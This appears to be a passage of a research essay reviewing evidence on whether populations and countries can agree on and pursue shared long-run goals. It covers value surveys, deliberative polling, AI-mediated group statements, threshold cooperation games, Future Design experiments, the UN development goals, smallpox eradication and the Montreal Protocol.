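- A random sample in Sweden, described in Overcoming Bias' *Mea Culpa*, cared a lot about relative income and cars but much less about relative leisure and car safety.
- *How much do we care about absolute versus relative income and consumption* reports that most people care about both, even for goods such as insurance that few would call status symbols.
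- *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* argues that the answers depend on how researchers set up the survey, and that people's real choices show more interest in absolute income.

The most relevant study for agreements between countries is *Positional and Egalitarian Concerns Over Macroeconomic Indicators* by Grolleau, Mzoughi and Weber (2025). They asked people about national figures such as poverty, unemployment and happiness, and tried to separate those who wanted their country to be ahead from those who simply preferred a lower figure. On several measures, most respondents wanted countries to be equal. The researchers suspect that earlier surveys exaggerated the desire to be ahead. However, governments may not pursue equality between countries even if voters want it, and the measures did not include security, where a rival's lead is most frightening.

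People who want to rank above others can still gain from some plans that make everyone richer. If a plan doubles everyone's income, the German who earns €3,000 when others earn €2,000 will get €6,000 when others get €4,000, and so will be richer and still ahead. Conflict arises when a plan changes who is ahead, as an equal division of new wealth might.

These surveys show that many people would give up a quarter or half of their income to be ahead of others, but not how many would turn down a thousandfold increase to stay ahead. Presumably far fewer would, but the rise from 33% to 48% at higher incomes suggests that rank may matter more to people once they are rich.

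### Whether values are converging

A future that nearly everyone prefers now may lose support if people's values diverge. The World Values Survey has asked people in many countries the same questions about values since 1981. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, used answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries to see whether national averages had become more alike.

Countries had moved further apart by 2022 on 27 of the 40 questions studied. The largest changes concerned personal freedom and obedience. Differences between countries grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 61% on euthanasia. Between the first and latest surveys in each country, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in children fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan.

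Some of this divergence is between places moving in the same direction. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada between 2000 and 2020, and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew by half. Hong Kong might eventually catch up, in which case the growing gap would reflect a delay rather than a lasting disagreement. The Pakistani answers about obedience are harder to explain as a delay.

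The divergence has also slowed. Among 33 countries with surveys in the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s, values diverged between the first two decades but not clearly between the last two. Neighbouring countries have become more alike. Countries within a region might therefore agree on a shared future more easily than the whole world could, though this would do little to help rival regions reach a bargain.

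Jackson and Medvedev found that wealthy countries had the most distinctive values, mostly because rich Western countries became more tolerant faster than others did. Rising wealth was not accompanied by the same change in most of Asia. This counts against the expectation that prosperity brings agreement, and it fits the suggestion in *Convergence and Compromise* that people's values may diverge as they become free to pursue what they care about. But the evidence is a correlation over four decades, during which migration, changes of government and the end of the Cold War also affected values. The 40 questions do not cover every value, and the samples may have missed groups such as indigenous peoples.

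*Is modernization widening cultural differences?* (Talhelm, 2026) argues that wealth helps people act on values they already have, so cultural differences grow as societies modernise. Talhelm's international evidence comes from an earlier analysis of the World Values Survey, so it does not independently confirm the divergence. He adds evidence from within China, which *Modernization Does Not Erase Cultural Differences. It Amplifies Them* (2026) summarises. Regions that traditionally grew rice, which required neighbours to share labour and water, have long been more collectivist than wheat-growing regions. Few people farm now, yet the differences in divorce rates and household types have grown since the 1980s. More money can widen these differences because it lets people choose either to buy a house for three generations or to live alone.

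Education may have the opposite effect. In a study of nearly 270,000 people in 95 countries, Cindel White and Michael Muthukrishna found that more educated people tend to have values closer to Western ones, according to LSE's *Higher education linked to Western cultural values worldwide* (2026). In 70% of the countries, their values were significantly closer to Americans' than those of less educated people were. Income and social status had no such association. If education causes this difference, more of it could make countries' values more alike, but by making them more Western, which many people would not consider neutral.

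Those results also suggest that surveys with many educated participants can understate how much ideals differ between cultures. Hornsey and colleagues found almost no direct link between education and personal ideals. But in their second study, the difference between holistic and other cultures was larger among people with less education, the group their panels were most likely to miss.

### Where the common ground ends

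Most people in these surveys want to be healthy, free and fairly happy, and to have much more money than they have now. They would probably choose a future that offered all this over the present, as long as it required little of them in return. They agree less when a question includes a trade-off. For example, between a third and a half of respondents would accept a lower income to be ahead of others. People agree least on moral rules that they want everyone to follow, such as those on abortion or obedience, and these are hard to leave out of a description of a future society.

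Surveys about advanced AI could test whether the same pattern holds for the futures that Drexler and MacAskill have in mind. In 2025 and 2026, the Collective Intelligence Project asked people about AI in its Global Dialogues, and the AI company Anthropic interviewed many of its own users. Anthropic's sample leaves out people who lack access to its products or refuse to use them. Those who refuse may be the most likely to object to a future built around AI, so even if all users hoped for the same things, that would not show what nearly everyone wants.

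A survey's questions matter as much as its sample. If a survey asked only about hopes, two people who want AI to cure cancer would appear to agree, even if they disagreed about how much power to give one company to get the cure sooner.

Researchers could run a better test by describing one future in detail, including its drawbacks, and randomly assigning participants to different baselines. They could see how quickly support falls as they add detail, and how much it depends on the baseline. None of the surveys described here did this. The surveys also recorded what people thought on their own, often within minutes, and people may change their minds after hearing from those who disagree.

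## Experiments on reaching agreement and on acting for a shared goal

In a deliberative poll, researchers question a random sample, bring its members together to discuss the issues with one another and with experts, and then ask the same questions again. A control group answers the questions both times but doesn't join the discussion.

*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes a large American poll of this kind. In September 2019, 526 registered voters spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy in groups of about 13. On 26 of the 47 proposals they considered, many Republicans and Democrats started at opposite extremes. By the end, the parties had moved closer together on 20 of those 26. Republican opinion shifted by up to 40 percentage points on the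 most hardline immigration proposals, and Democrats moved about as far on the most ambitious plans for redistribution. The 844 people in the control group hardly changed their views.

The organisers did not ask for a joint decision, because they wanted to know what people thought without pressure to conform. The parties could therefore move closer and still disagree. Fishkin and colleagues also count a change as depolarisation if both parties' average ratings end up on the same side of the scale. If Republicans moved from 4 to 5.5 out of 10 and Democrats from 7 to 9, both would now support the proposal, although the gap between them would have grown from 3 points to 3.5.

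Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, questioned the participants again ten months later. Most of the movement in their policy views had not lasted, and the remaining difference from the control group was too small to detect. PolicyEd, an educational website, reports that the participants' feelings about the other party had mostly reverted too.

The weekend did have a lasting effect on voting. A year later, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points among participants and by 3.8 points in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute the difference to greater political engagement. People who had taken little interest in politics became more likely to vote and to know which party controlled Congress.

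Fishkin and colleagues argue that a deliberative poll still serves its purpose if participants return to their old views, because it is meant to find out what a well-informed public would recommend. That is a good answer if a government can act on the recommendation at once, but a 50-year plan needs people to keep supporting it. At a later event on election rules, Republican support for online voter registration rose from 30% to 48% over the weekend, then fell to 38% three months later. If the gain kept shrinking at that rate, less than one percentage point would remain after a year.

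### Group statements written by AI

A weekend in a hotel is expensive, and only a few hundred people can attend. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of a quicker method on 5,734 people in the UK. The system is called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people who reason together under ideal conditions will come to agree.

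Participants usually worked in groups of five, and each privately wrote a short opinion on every question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these predicted rankings to run a simulated election and showed the group the leading statements. Members ranked these statements and criticised the winner, and the system wrote revised versions for another vote. Each question took about 15 minutes.

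To compare the system with people, the researchers paid one member of each of 75 groups to act as mediator, with a large bonus for writing the statement the group liked best. Members preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time. The human mediators had some training but were not professionals, and they could not revise their statements after criticism.

The groups also became less divided. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of members on each side, so a group split four to one scores 60 and a group split three to two scores 20. The average score rose by about eight points. In a group of five, one person changing sides usually moves the score by 40 points, so the average rise was equivalent to about one person switching in every five groups. Agreement did not rise when members only read and rated one another's opinions.

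The mediation itself may matter more than the AI. In an exploratory analysis, opinions converged similarly in rounds where the group preferred the human mediator's statement.

People can also endorse a statement without agreeing with it. Tessler and colleagues note that some members may have approved a statement because it described their disagreement fairly. Such a statement can be a good starting point for negotiations, but it doesn't give planners a common goal. A system trained to win approval might also favour wording vague enough for each side to interpret in its own way.

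The researchers surveyed opinions only just before and just after the sessions, so it is unknown whether the agreement lasted. The questions were about current British policy. In an online citizens' assembly, 200 people discussed the one closest to a long-run goal, which was about cutting net emissions to zero. Support rose from 75% to 80%, but the statistical evidence for a shift was weak. The assembly's views on Brexit did not change.

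### Follow-ups and criticisms

Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) consider whether the method could work for very large groups in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* They begin with a trilemma described by James Fishkin, who also ran the Dallas poll: it is hard to include everyone, hear them equally and have them think carefully, all at once. Software can read thousands of opinions in the time a human mediator needs for a few. But the original experiments used groups of no more than five, and larger groups contain more small minorities.

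*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) gives a reason to worry about those minorities. The researchers collected 1,000 opinions from Americans on each of two topics, tariffs and how AI is changing people's lives, and had several language models summarise them. Every model represented the opinions of people who considered themselves in the minority less well than other people's opinions.

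The Habermas Machine did better on this in its small groups. Minorities made up 29% of members on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. Because these are averages, a particular minority could still have had no influence. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) therefore proposes building in a voting rule that lets any minority avoid the statements it dislikes most. But the number of possible statements is practically unlimited, so the system can consider only a sample.

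Other critics object to making agreement the aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that the system is based on a misreading of Habermas, who did not think that discussion should be steered towards consensus. It also cites Palomo Hernández, who points out that the choice of training data and voting rule already builds in a view of what discussion is for. These objections matter more for a goal meant to guide a society for decades than when people just need a text they can all sign, because people who feel that software steered them into a bargain may not keep to it.

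Some people would also refuse to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which 1,850 Germans were less willing to join a discussion if AI helped to run it, especially those already sceptical of AI. They had not seen what such a system produces, and might change their minds if they did. But if sceptics stay away, agreement among those who attend is weaker evidence of agreement in the whole population.

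Researchers also cannot avoid the problem by simulating the sceptics. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) gave AI agents the starting answers of people in 100 real groups that had discussed a logic puzzle. The AI groups reached full consensus more often than the human groups, by 34 to 44 percentage points depending on model type and scoring method. The raw gap arose partly because about a fifth of the people never posted, while the agents almost always did, but a large gap remained when Shao matched participation. Agreement among the agents also did not indicate that they had found the right answer.

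### Imagining an ideal society

Agreeing on a goal might change what people intend to do, what they do during an experiment, or what they go on doing for years. There is much less evidence about the long-term effects than about the other two.

In *Functions of Utopia* (2018), the psychologist Julian Fernando and colleagues distinguished three possible effects of imagining an ideal society: it might make people want to change their own society, make them more critical of it, or give them a pleasant escape from it. In one study, participants prompted to think about a utopia expressed stronger intentions to criticise and change society. Another study suggested that order matters, with people becoming more willing to act when they first pictured the ideal and then compared it with their own society.

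This fits a warning from theorists of utopia that some visions make people complacent. A person who merely enjoys such a vision may feel less need to act. *Utopia and Ideology in Cultural Dynamics*, a review of this research, reports that frightening visions can also motivate people by showing them what to avoid.

The participants each described their own ideal society, so their motivation did not depend on agreement. A socialist and a libertarian could both become more motivated to act and then work against each other. To test whether a shared vision motivates people, researchers would have to give everyone the same one, including people who disliked parts of it.

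In eight studies published in 2013 as *Collective Futures*, Paul Bain and colleagues asked people to imagine society in 2050 after a particular change, such as the legalisation of marijuana or success in limiting climate change. Participants who expected the change to make people warmer and more moral were more likely to support it now. Expectations about crime, technology or the economy predicted support less consistently. This suggests that planners who describe only wealth and inventions may persuade few people. But the link is a correlation, and it may arise because people who already favour a policy expect better results from it.

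### Specific goals and their side effects

In 2011 Ad Kleingeld and colleagues combined the results of earlier studies of work groups and found that groups with specific, difficult goals performed considerably better than groups with vague ones, by about 0.8 of a standard deviation. But groups performed much worse when members whose work depended on one another each tried to maximise their own results.

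Goals can also encourage cheating. In a 2004 experiment by Maurice Schweitzer and colleagues, people made words out of sets of letters and reported their own scores. Those who had missed a specific goal were more likely to exaggerate than those told to do their best, especially when they had only just missed it.

The tasks in this research usually take minutes or months, and their results are countable. A goal such as a flourishing society in 2100 is neither specific nor countable. Planners could replace it with something measurable, such as income or years of schooling, but this would give officials a number to exaggerate.

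### When a group has to do enough

Countries pursuing a common goal have no manager, as groups in the workplace usually do. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg designed games in which players without a leader must jointly contribute enough to prevent a disaster. For *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), they had 400 students in Germany play in groups of ten. Each player could contribute up to ten chips that cost €0.10 each and up to ten that cost €1 each. Every chip contributed earned each player in the group €0.05. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15. Before contributing, each player proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

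If everyone contributes 15 chips, the group reaches exactly 150. A player who then holds back one expensive chip saves €1 but loses €15, so nobody gains by breaking a promise. Eight of ten groups avoided the loss, and all ten did when the players knew the threshold but not the size of the loss.

In another version, the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. Within that range, each extra chip reduces the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each player. Adding the €0.05 payment, a €1 chip returns €0.20 to the player who contributes it and €2 to the group. Everyone would gain if they all contributed everything, but each player does better by keeping the expensive chips. The same free-riding problem makes it hard to fund moral public goods.

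Average contributions fell from 151 chips to 77, while the average proposed target rose from 152 to 166. Many players said afterwards that they had used their proposals to encourage others to contribute.

In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) then looked for the amount of uncertainty at which cooperation breaks down. If the threshold lies somewhere in a range W chips wide, an extra chip lowers a player's expected loss by €15/W. After the €0.05 payment, an expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95, so it is worth buying only if W is below 15/0.95, or about 15.8. The theory therefore predicts success when the range is 10 chips wide and failure when it is 20. The table shows the results for ten groups in each version.

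| Possible threshold | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the second row each had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. In the last three rows, only one of the 30 groups had any chance of avoiding it, and that chance was 7%.

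In these games the players already agree on which disaster to avoid, but they still fail if they don't know how much effort is enough. A goal such as a just or happy society rarely has a threshold, so each contribution makes it only slightly more likely, and people are always tempted to leave the work to others.

### Warnings, interim targets and longer games

Students who play only once cannot learn whom to trust, so *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) used a ten-round game with 240 people in Australia. Groups of six had to contribute enough to reach a threshold, or they would lose 90% of their remaining money. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, and others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed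 the range.

| What players knew about the threshold | Average group contribution | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly $120 | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 42% |
| Narrowed to $84 to $156 | $109 | 38% |
| Narrowed to $108 to $132 | $124 | 61% |

Uncertainty again made failure more likely, and only the precise warning clearly raised contributions. Each version had only ten groups, so the rise from 42% to 61% could be due to chance. Even after the precise warning, only two of the ten groups reached the $132 that would have made them safe, although this would have cost each player $22 over the whole game.

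Contributions fell by 15%, compared with about half in the German games. The direction of the effect therefore seems reliable, but its size depends on the rules. Neither figure is a good basis for predicting how much countries will do.

Hurlstone and colleagues also describe earlier experiments in which the threshold was certain and other measures helped groups reach it. In one, software forced half the players to contribute heavily in the first three rounds and the rest to contribute nothing, which left the first half poor and the second half rich. Without pledges, groups tended to continue in that pattern. They succeeded far more often when players could make non-binding pledges, because the rich players used them to promise to make up the difference. In another experiment, a compulsory interim threshold halfway through modestly improved the chance of reaching the final one. Long-run plans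 could use interim targets in the same way, provided that there is a penalty for missing one.

### How far contributions follow targets

Under the Paris Agreement on climate change, countries share a goal, choose their own pledges and review one another's progress. For *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations* (2016), Barrett and Dannenberg had 195 students play a game with these features in groups of five. Each group could contribute up to 100 chips. If it contributed 50 or fewer, each member was certain to lose €20. Each chip above 50 reduced that risk by two percentage points. The players proposed targets, and the middle proposal became the group's target. They then made pledges and contributed in two stages.

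In every version of the game, average pledges were below the target and average contributions were below the pledges. Groups that set the highest possible target, 100 chips, contributed 70 on average, while groups with lower targets contributed 59. At those averages, the risk of disaster is 60% and 82%, respectively.

The comparison may also exaggerate the effect of the target, because cooperative people probably choose higher targets and would have contributed more anyway. The reviews, in which players graded one another from 1 to 6, provide a better test. Some groups graded after the pledges, some between the two stages of contributions, some at the end, and some not at all. Grading the pledges raised proposed targets by about 13 chips but did not clearly raise contributions. Grading at the end raised targets by a similar amount and contributions by 19%, a difference that narrowly missed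 the usual standards of statistical significance.

Barrett and Dannenberg's regressions help explain this. Higher targets led to higher pledges, which led people to expect more from one another. Those expectations were the best predictor of what people gave. Among players with the same pledges and expectations, a higher target made no clear difference to how much they gave. A rough calculation from all the estimates suggests that groups gave about 5 more chips when the target was 10 chips higher, though several of the estimates are too imprecise to rely on.

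Low early contributions also easily damaged other players' expectations. Of the 39 groups, 11 contributed at least 75 chips, and only one of those 11 included a player who had given five or fewer in the first stage. The six groups that contributed 50 or fewer had an average of 1.7 such players. The other players saw how little these players had given and cut their own contributions in the second stage.

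Agreements may work better if countries negotiate one commitment that applies to all of them, such as a minimum carbon price, as the economist Martin Weitzman proposed. In the five-player game, an expensive chip above 50 returns €0.45 to the person who pays €1 for it. But if a player's proposal makes all five contribute one more chip, that player gets back €2.25, and so gains by sincerely proposing an ambitious target. Hofmann, Kyriacou and Schmidt (2022), in *A Model United Nations Experiment on Climate Negotiations*, tested the idea with people who take part in simulated United Nations debates, and their results support it. The calculation assumes that everyone keeps to the common commitment, which is the hardest part for sovereign states to guarantee.

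### Speaking for people who are not there

Players in the climate games who failed to contribute enough suffered the loss themselves, but when losses unfold over several decades, much of them falls on other people. Researchers in Japan have developed a method called Future Design, in which some members of a group speak for future generations.

In a 2014 experiment at Kochi University of Technology, students played in chains of three-person "generations". Each generation chose whether to take 3,600 yen or 2,700 yen to divide among themselves. If they took the larger sum, both options shrank by 900 yen for the next generation. In some chains, one of the three had instructions to negotiate on behalf of later generations, although this person was still paid from the present generation's money.

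With such a spokesperson, 60% of the generations chose the sustainable option, compared with 28% without one. By the end of the discussion, 54% of the other two members favoured the sustainable option, compared with 28% of people in the ordinary groups. The spokesperson made the most difference in groups where at least one member had scored as less cooperative on a separate test. When all three members were cooperative, about half the groups chose the sustainable option with or without a spokesperson.

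The effect is large, but the experiment was small, with 60 generations in only 12 chains. Each generation could see what earlier ones had chosen, so their decisions were not independent. The researchers also suspect that Japanese students may have been unusually willing to play the role their professors gave them. When another team ran the game in Bangladesh, rural groups chose the sustainable option much more often than urban ones, so results from one place may not hold in another.

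Even if the results are taken at face value, the method slowed the decline but did not stop it. If 60% of generations choose sustainably, five generations will reduce the sixth generation's options by 1,800 yen on average, compared with 3,240 yen if only 28% do. At the 60% rate, the chance that all five will choose sustainably is about 8%, if their choices are independent.

The game also leaves out much of what makes real sacrifices for the future difficult. The next generation was sitting in a waiting room, and the players could be sure that the money they left would reach it. A town that saves for 2060 has to trust a dozen or more future councils not to spend the money. Small stakes may also make people more generous than they would be with their pensions or jobs. But laws, friendships and reputations help people in real societies keep promises, and strangers in a laboratory have almost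 none of these. It is therefore unclear whether such experiments overstate or understate how well people would cooperate over decades.

Field trials come closer to real decisions. In the Japanese town of Yahaba, some groups of residents played the part of people living in 2060 and negotiated with groups representing the present over the town's future and what policies it should adopt. Several other local governments have since tried the method. The workshops show that ordinary people can do the exercise and that it changes what they discuss and propose, but they have not yet shown that it changes how a town spends its money ten years later. Researchers could test this by randomly choosing which of several dozen towns use the method and tracking all the towns' budgets through several elections.

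## What happened when societies set long-run goals

Governments have pursued shared goals for decades at a time, across whole populations. These cases have no control group, so to judge whether a goal worked, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without it. Several teams have tried this for the development goals that the United Nations drew up after 2000.

### The Millennium Development Goals

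In September 2000, leaders of 189 countries adopted the UN's Millennium Declaration. Officials from the UN and other international agencies then drew eight Millennium Development Goals (MDGs) from it, most with numerical targets for 2015. For example, countries were to halve the share of people in extreme poverty and cut child mortality by two-thirds. Nearly every government accepted the goals, but poor people had little say in them. Kenny and Sumner call the declaration "legally toothless" and point out that its targets largely repeated those of earlier UN summits. Governments had promised universal education as early as 1934.

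Child mortality in developing countries fell from 100 deaths per 1,000 births in 1990 to 47 in 2015. This was a great improvement, though short of the two-thirds reduction targeted in the Millennium Development Goals. It is hard to tell from this decline how much the goals contributed, because progress was measured from 1990, and ten of the 25 years had passed before the goals existed. Rising incomes and better medicine could also explain part of the decline.

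Whether a country met its target is a poor guide to whether the target helped. Suppose one country's child mortality falls by 5% every year from 1990 to 2015. The country meets the target with a total cut of 72%, but the goals changed nothing. In another country, mortality stays level throughout the 1990s and then falls by 5% a year. That country misses the target with a cut of 54%, even though the goals might have made a difference there.

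Some targets also required far more of poor countries. To halve the share of people without clean water, a country where 20% of people had clean water would need to raise that share to 60%, while a country that started at 80% would need to reach only 90%.

### Did progress speed up?

A better test is whether progress sped up after 2000. In *Causal Inference and the Millennium Development Goals (MDGs)*, Friedman (2013) looked for the year in which each of 19 indicators changed pace. He fitted a trend that could bend once, tried every year from 1992 to 2008 as the turning point, and kept the year that fit best. If progress sped up before 2001, the goals could not have been the cause.

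Across all the countries studied, progress on ten indicators did not change pace. Progress on six, including infant and child mortality, sped up in 2000 or earlier. Only one indicator, countries' debt payments, improved faster from 2001 onwards, and progress on two slowed down. When Friedman left out countries with an unusually large influence on the results, or looked only at the poorest ones, still no more than three indicators sped up from 2001.

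Friedman suggests that the MDGs combined campaigns that had begun in the 1990s. For instance, a 1990 summit had already set ten-year goals for children's health and education. His results are therefore evidence against the declaration being a turning point, but not against global goals in general, since earlier goals may have helped cause the earlier improvements. He also accepts that the MDGs may have prevented a slowdown or helped particular regions.

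*Change of Pace* (McArthur and Rasmussen, 2017) projects each country's rate of progress before the Millennium Development Goals forward to 2015 and compares the result with what happened. By this measure, 21.0 to 29.7 million more people survived than would have at the earlier rates, about two-thirds of them in sub-Saharan Africa. Results for other goals were mixed.

| Outcome | Difference from the earlier trend |
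|---|---|
| Deaths of children under five | 8.8 to 17.3 million fewer |
| Deaths from HIV/AIDS | 8.7 million fewer |
| Deaths from tuberculosis | 3.1 million fewer |
| Deaths of mothers | 0.4 to 0.6 million fewer |
| People who had completed primary school | 111 million more |
| People in extreme poverty (by 2013) | 471 million fewer |
| People with improved sanitation | 19 million more |
| People with improved drinking water | 99 million fewer |
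| Undernourished people | 169 million more |

The range for children is wide because it depends on which earlier years set the trend. For example, a country has 100 child deaths per 1,000 births in 2000, and mortality then falls by 4% a year, reaching 54 in 2015. If mortality had been falling by 1% a year before 2000, that trend would have led to 86 in 2015, so the improvement over the trend is 32 deaths per 1,000 births. With an earlier decline of 2% a year, the trend would have led to 74, and the improvement is 20.

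McArthur and Rasmussen say that they did not test whether the goals caused these differences. McArthur also disclosed that he had managed the UN Millennium Project, which advised the UN on how to achieve the goals, so he had some stake in the answer.

McArthur and Rasmussen criticise Friedman for looking only for turning points. Progress might begin to recover from a bad spell in 1995, for example, but reach an unprecedented speed only after 2005. Friedman also measured the share of young people living with HIV. McArthur and Rasmussen point out that treatment keeps infected people alive, so that share can stay high while deaths fall. Their measure is better for HIV. On child mortality, the two studies conflict less than they seem to, because progress could have started to speed up before 2000 and still been faster afterwards.

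Other studies do not settle the matter. The Institute of Economic Affairs' *Did the Millennium Development Goals change trends in child mortality?* describes an analysis of 129 developing countries. The goals were meant to reduce child mortality by leading governments and donors to expand health spending, clean water, sanitation and immunisation. The analysis found no such effect across the whole sample, although child mortality did fall faster between 2000 and 2010. *Poverty reduction during 1990–2013* (2018) found that poverty fell faster in countries that started with more of it, and that this catching-up accelerated. But nearly all countries adopted the goals at once, so researchers cannot easily separate the goals' effect from that of other changes at the time, such as changes in commodity prices.

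The most plausible benefit of the Millennium Development Goals (MDGs) was that they attracted money to health programmes. Donors gave nearly five times as much for population programmes in 2009 as in 1999. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria paid out its first grants in 2003, the year the United States launched a large AIDS programme. Both programmes helped spread treatment that saved millions of lives, but they might have existed without the MDGs, because activists, scientists and some politicians were already demanding action on AIDS.

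The same list included targets for sanitation and hunger with the same deadline, but progress on them hardly sped up. McArthur and Rasmussen ask which institutions, if any, were responsible for those targets. Health had well-funded organisations, active researchers and a treatment that worked, and targets without these seem to have achieved much less.

### The Sustainable Development Goals

In 2015 the UN replaced the Millennium Development Goals with 17 Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), which apply to rich countries as well as poor ones and run to 2030. *Assessing the Impact of Global Goals* (Biermann, Hickmann and Sénit) describes two years of intense negotiation in which governments agreed on 169 targets. Some are precise, such as reducing deaths of young children to no more than 25 per 1,000 births. Others are to "promote" or "strengthen" something, and it is hard to say when governments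 have done enough to meet them.

The same three researchers led a team of 61 scholars who reviewed more than 3,000 studies of the SDGs' political effects, published between 2016 and April 2021. Most of the changes the team found were in how people talk about policy, rather than in laws, policies or institutions. By then 176 countries had presented voluntary progress reviews at the UN, and some had set up new offices or committees. But the team found little sign that governments had moved money towards the goals, and governments tended to choose goals that matched their existing plans. Paraguay, for instance, already had a national plan for 2030, which dates from 2014, a year before the SDGs.

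Talk can still have consequences, since campaigners in several countries have used the goals to hold governments to their promises. The review covers less than six years, and new laws and budgets may take longer. However, it found cases in which the language of the goals provided cover for actions that went against them, as when companies presented business as usual as a contribution to sustainability.

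Most of the Sustainable Development Goal targets are off track. Of the 139 targets with enough data to show a trend, 15% are on track or already met, 21% show moderate progress and 32% show marginal progress, according to the United Nations' *The Sustainable Development Goals Report 2026*. Another 17% have stagnated, and 15% are worse than in 2015. A year earlier, the UN had rated 18% as on track and 17% as making moderate progress, according to IDDRI's *Happy birthday Sustainable Development Goals*.

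We don't know how the world would have done without the SDGs, so we cannot conclude from these figures that the goals failed, or from a met target that a goal succeeded. Kharas, McArthur and Onyechi (2024), in *How is the world doing on the SDGs?*, therefore compared countries' average rates of progress before and after 2015. Of the 20 indicators with enough data, the rate of progress rose for three, did not change for eight and fell for nine. Covid cannot fully explain the shortfalls, because many were already visible before 2020.

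The three areas where progress sped up were new HIV infections, access to HIV treatment and access to electricity. The two HIV areas still had their own funders and targets. As under the MDGs, the best results came where an organisation was already working on a specific problem.

Progress can slow even when things are going well. In Ethiopia, the share of people with HIV who receive treatment rose from 3% to 59% between 2005 and 2015, then to 83% by 2022. The average annual gain fell from 5.6 percentage points to 3.4, partly because fewer people were left to reach.

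*Country-specific progress toward the Sustainable Development Goals* (Xing, Lu and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison for 117 indicators in 167 countries. After 2015, progress improved in 44% of all cases and worsened in 43%. It improved more often than it worsened where a country had scored below 50% on an indicator in 2015 (25% of all cases against 16%), but less often where the country had scored above 70% (10% against 16%).

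Faster progress after 2015 in the countries that were furthest behind does not by itself show that the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs) helped them. A country can score low in 2015 because it had a bad year, which makes its progress look slow before 2015 and fast afterwards, even if only its luck has changed. Countries with high scores also have less room to improve.

Support for the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs) has been less secure than their unanimous adoption in 2015 suggested. IISD's *SDSN Report Confirms Strong Global Commitment to SDGs Despite Headwinds* reports that more than 170 of the UN's 193 members backed resolutions on sustainable development in 2025. The SDSN's *Sustainable Development Report 2026* names the United States and Argentina as the only countries that systematically opposed them. In 2025 the US government also openly rejected the SDGs, and aid from rich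 countries fell by 23.1%, the largest annual drop on record. Four US presidential elections fall between 2015 and the goals' 2030 deadline, and any of them could change the country's position. A goal for 2100 would be exposed to many more.

The clearest achievement of the SDGs may be better statistics. The UN's database covered 115 indicators in 2016 and 233 in 2026, and the share with good coverage of countries rose from about a third to almost 70%. Without the goals, probably no one would have collected all these figures. They will help future planners, but better data does not by itself reduce hunger or improve education.

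### Goals with a measurable end

The campaign against smallpox had a much narrower aim, which was to reduce cases to zero. Member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted it in 1959, after a proposal from the Soviet Union. For several years they gave it little money, and progress was slow. In 1967 the WHO began a better-funded campaign, when the disease still infected more than ten million people a year. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977.

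The goal of eradicating smallpox was the same before and after 1967, so the goal alone can't explain the success. Both the budget and the method changed. The original plan relied on vaccinating most of the population. During an outbreak in Nigeria, health workers who were short of vaccine found they could stop the disease by tracing cases quickly and vaccinating the people around them. The WHO made this approach central to the campaign.

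Even without a global goal, many countries would probably have eliminated smallpox eventually, as rich countries already had. But any country that still had the disease could reinfect the others, so they all had to keep vaccinating until the last country eliminated it. Individual governments had no strong reason to pay for eradication in Somalia. A common goal, with an organisation to pursue it, gave them a way to share the cost, and it is difficult to imagine eradication by 1977 without such a goal.

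Nearly everyone benefits from the end of smallpox, which makes it one of the best examples of a broadly beneficial future that people deliberately brought about. But the eradication campaign did not always have people's consent. The historian Paul Greenough has documented cases in South Asia in which vaccination teams forced their way into homes and held people down.

The Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer, also had a measurable goal. In 1987 two dozen countries agreed that by the end of the century they would halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans. As the science became clearer and substitutes improved, they tightened the treaty until it required rich countries to stop producing CFCs almost entirely by 1996. Poorer countries had longer to comply and received money to help them. Every member of the UN eventually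 joined.

The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside it, which gave them a reason to join. Players in the laboratory pledge games had no similar penalty for partners who broke a promise. Scientists can also measure CFCs in the air without relying on governments' reports. In 2018 they announced that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Others later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again.

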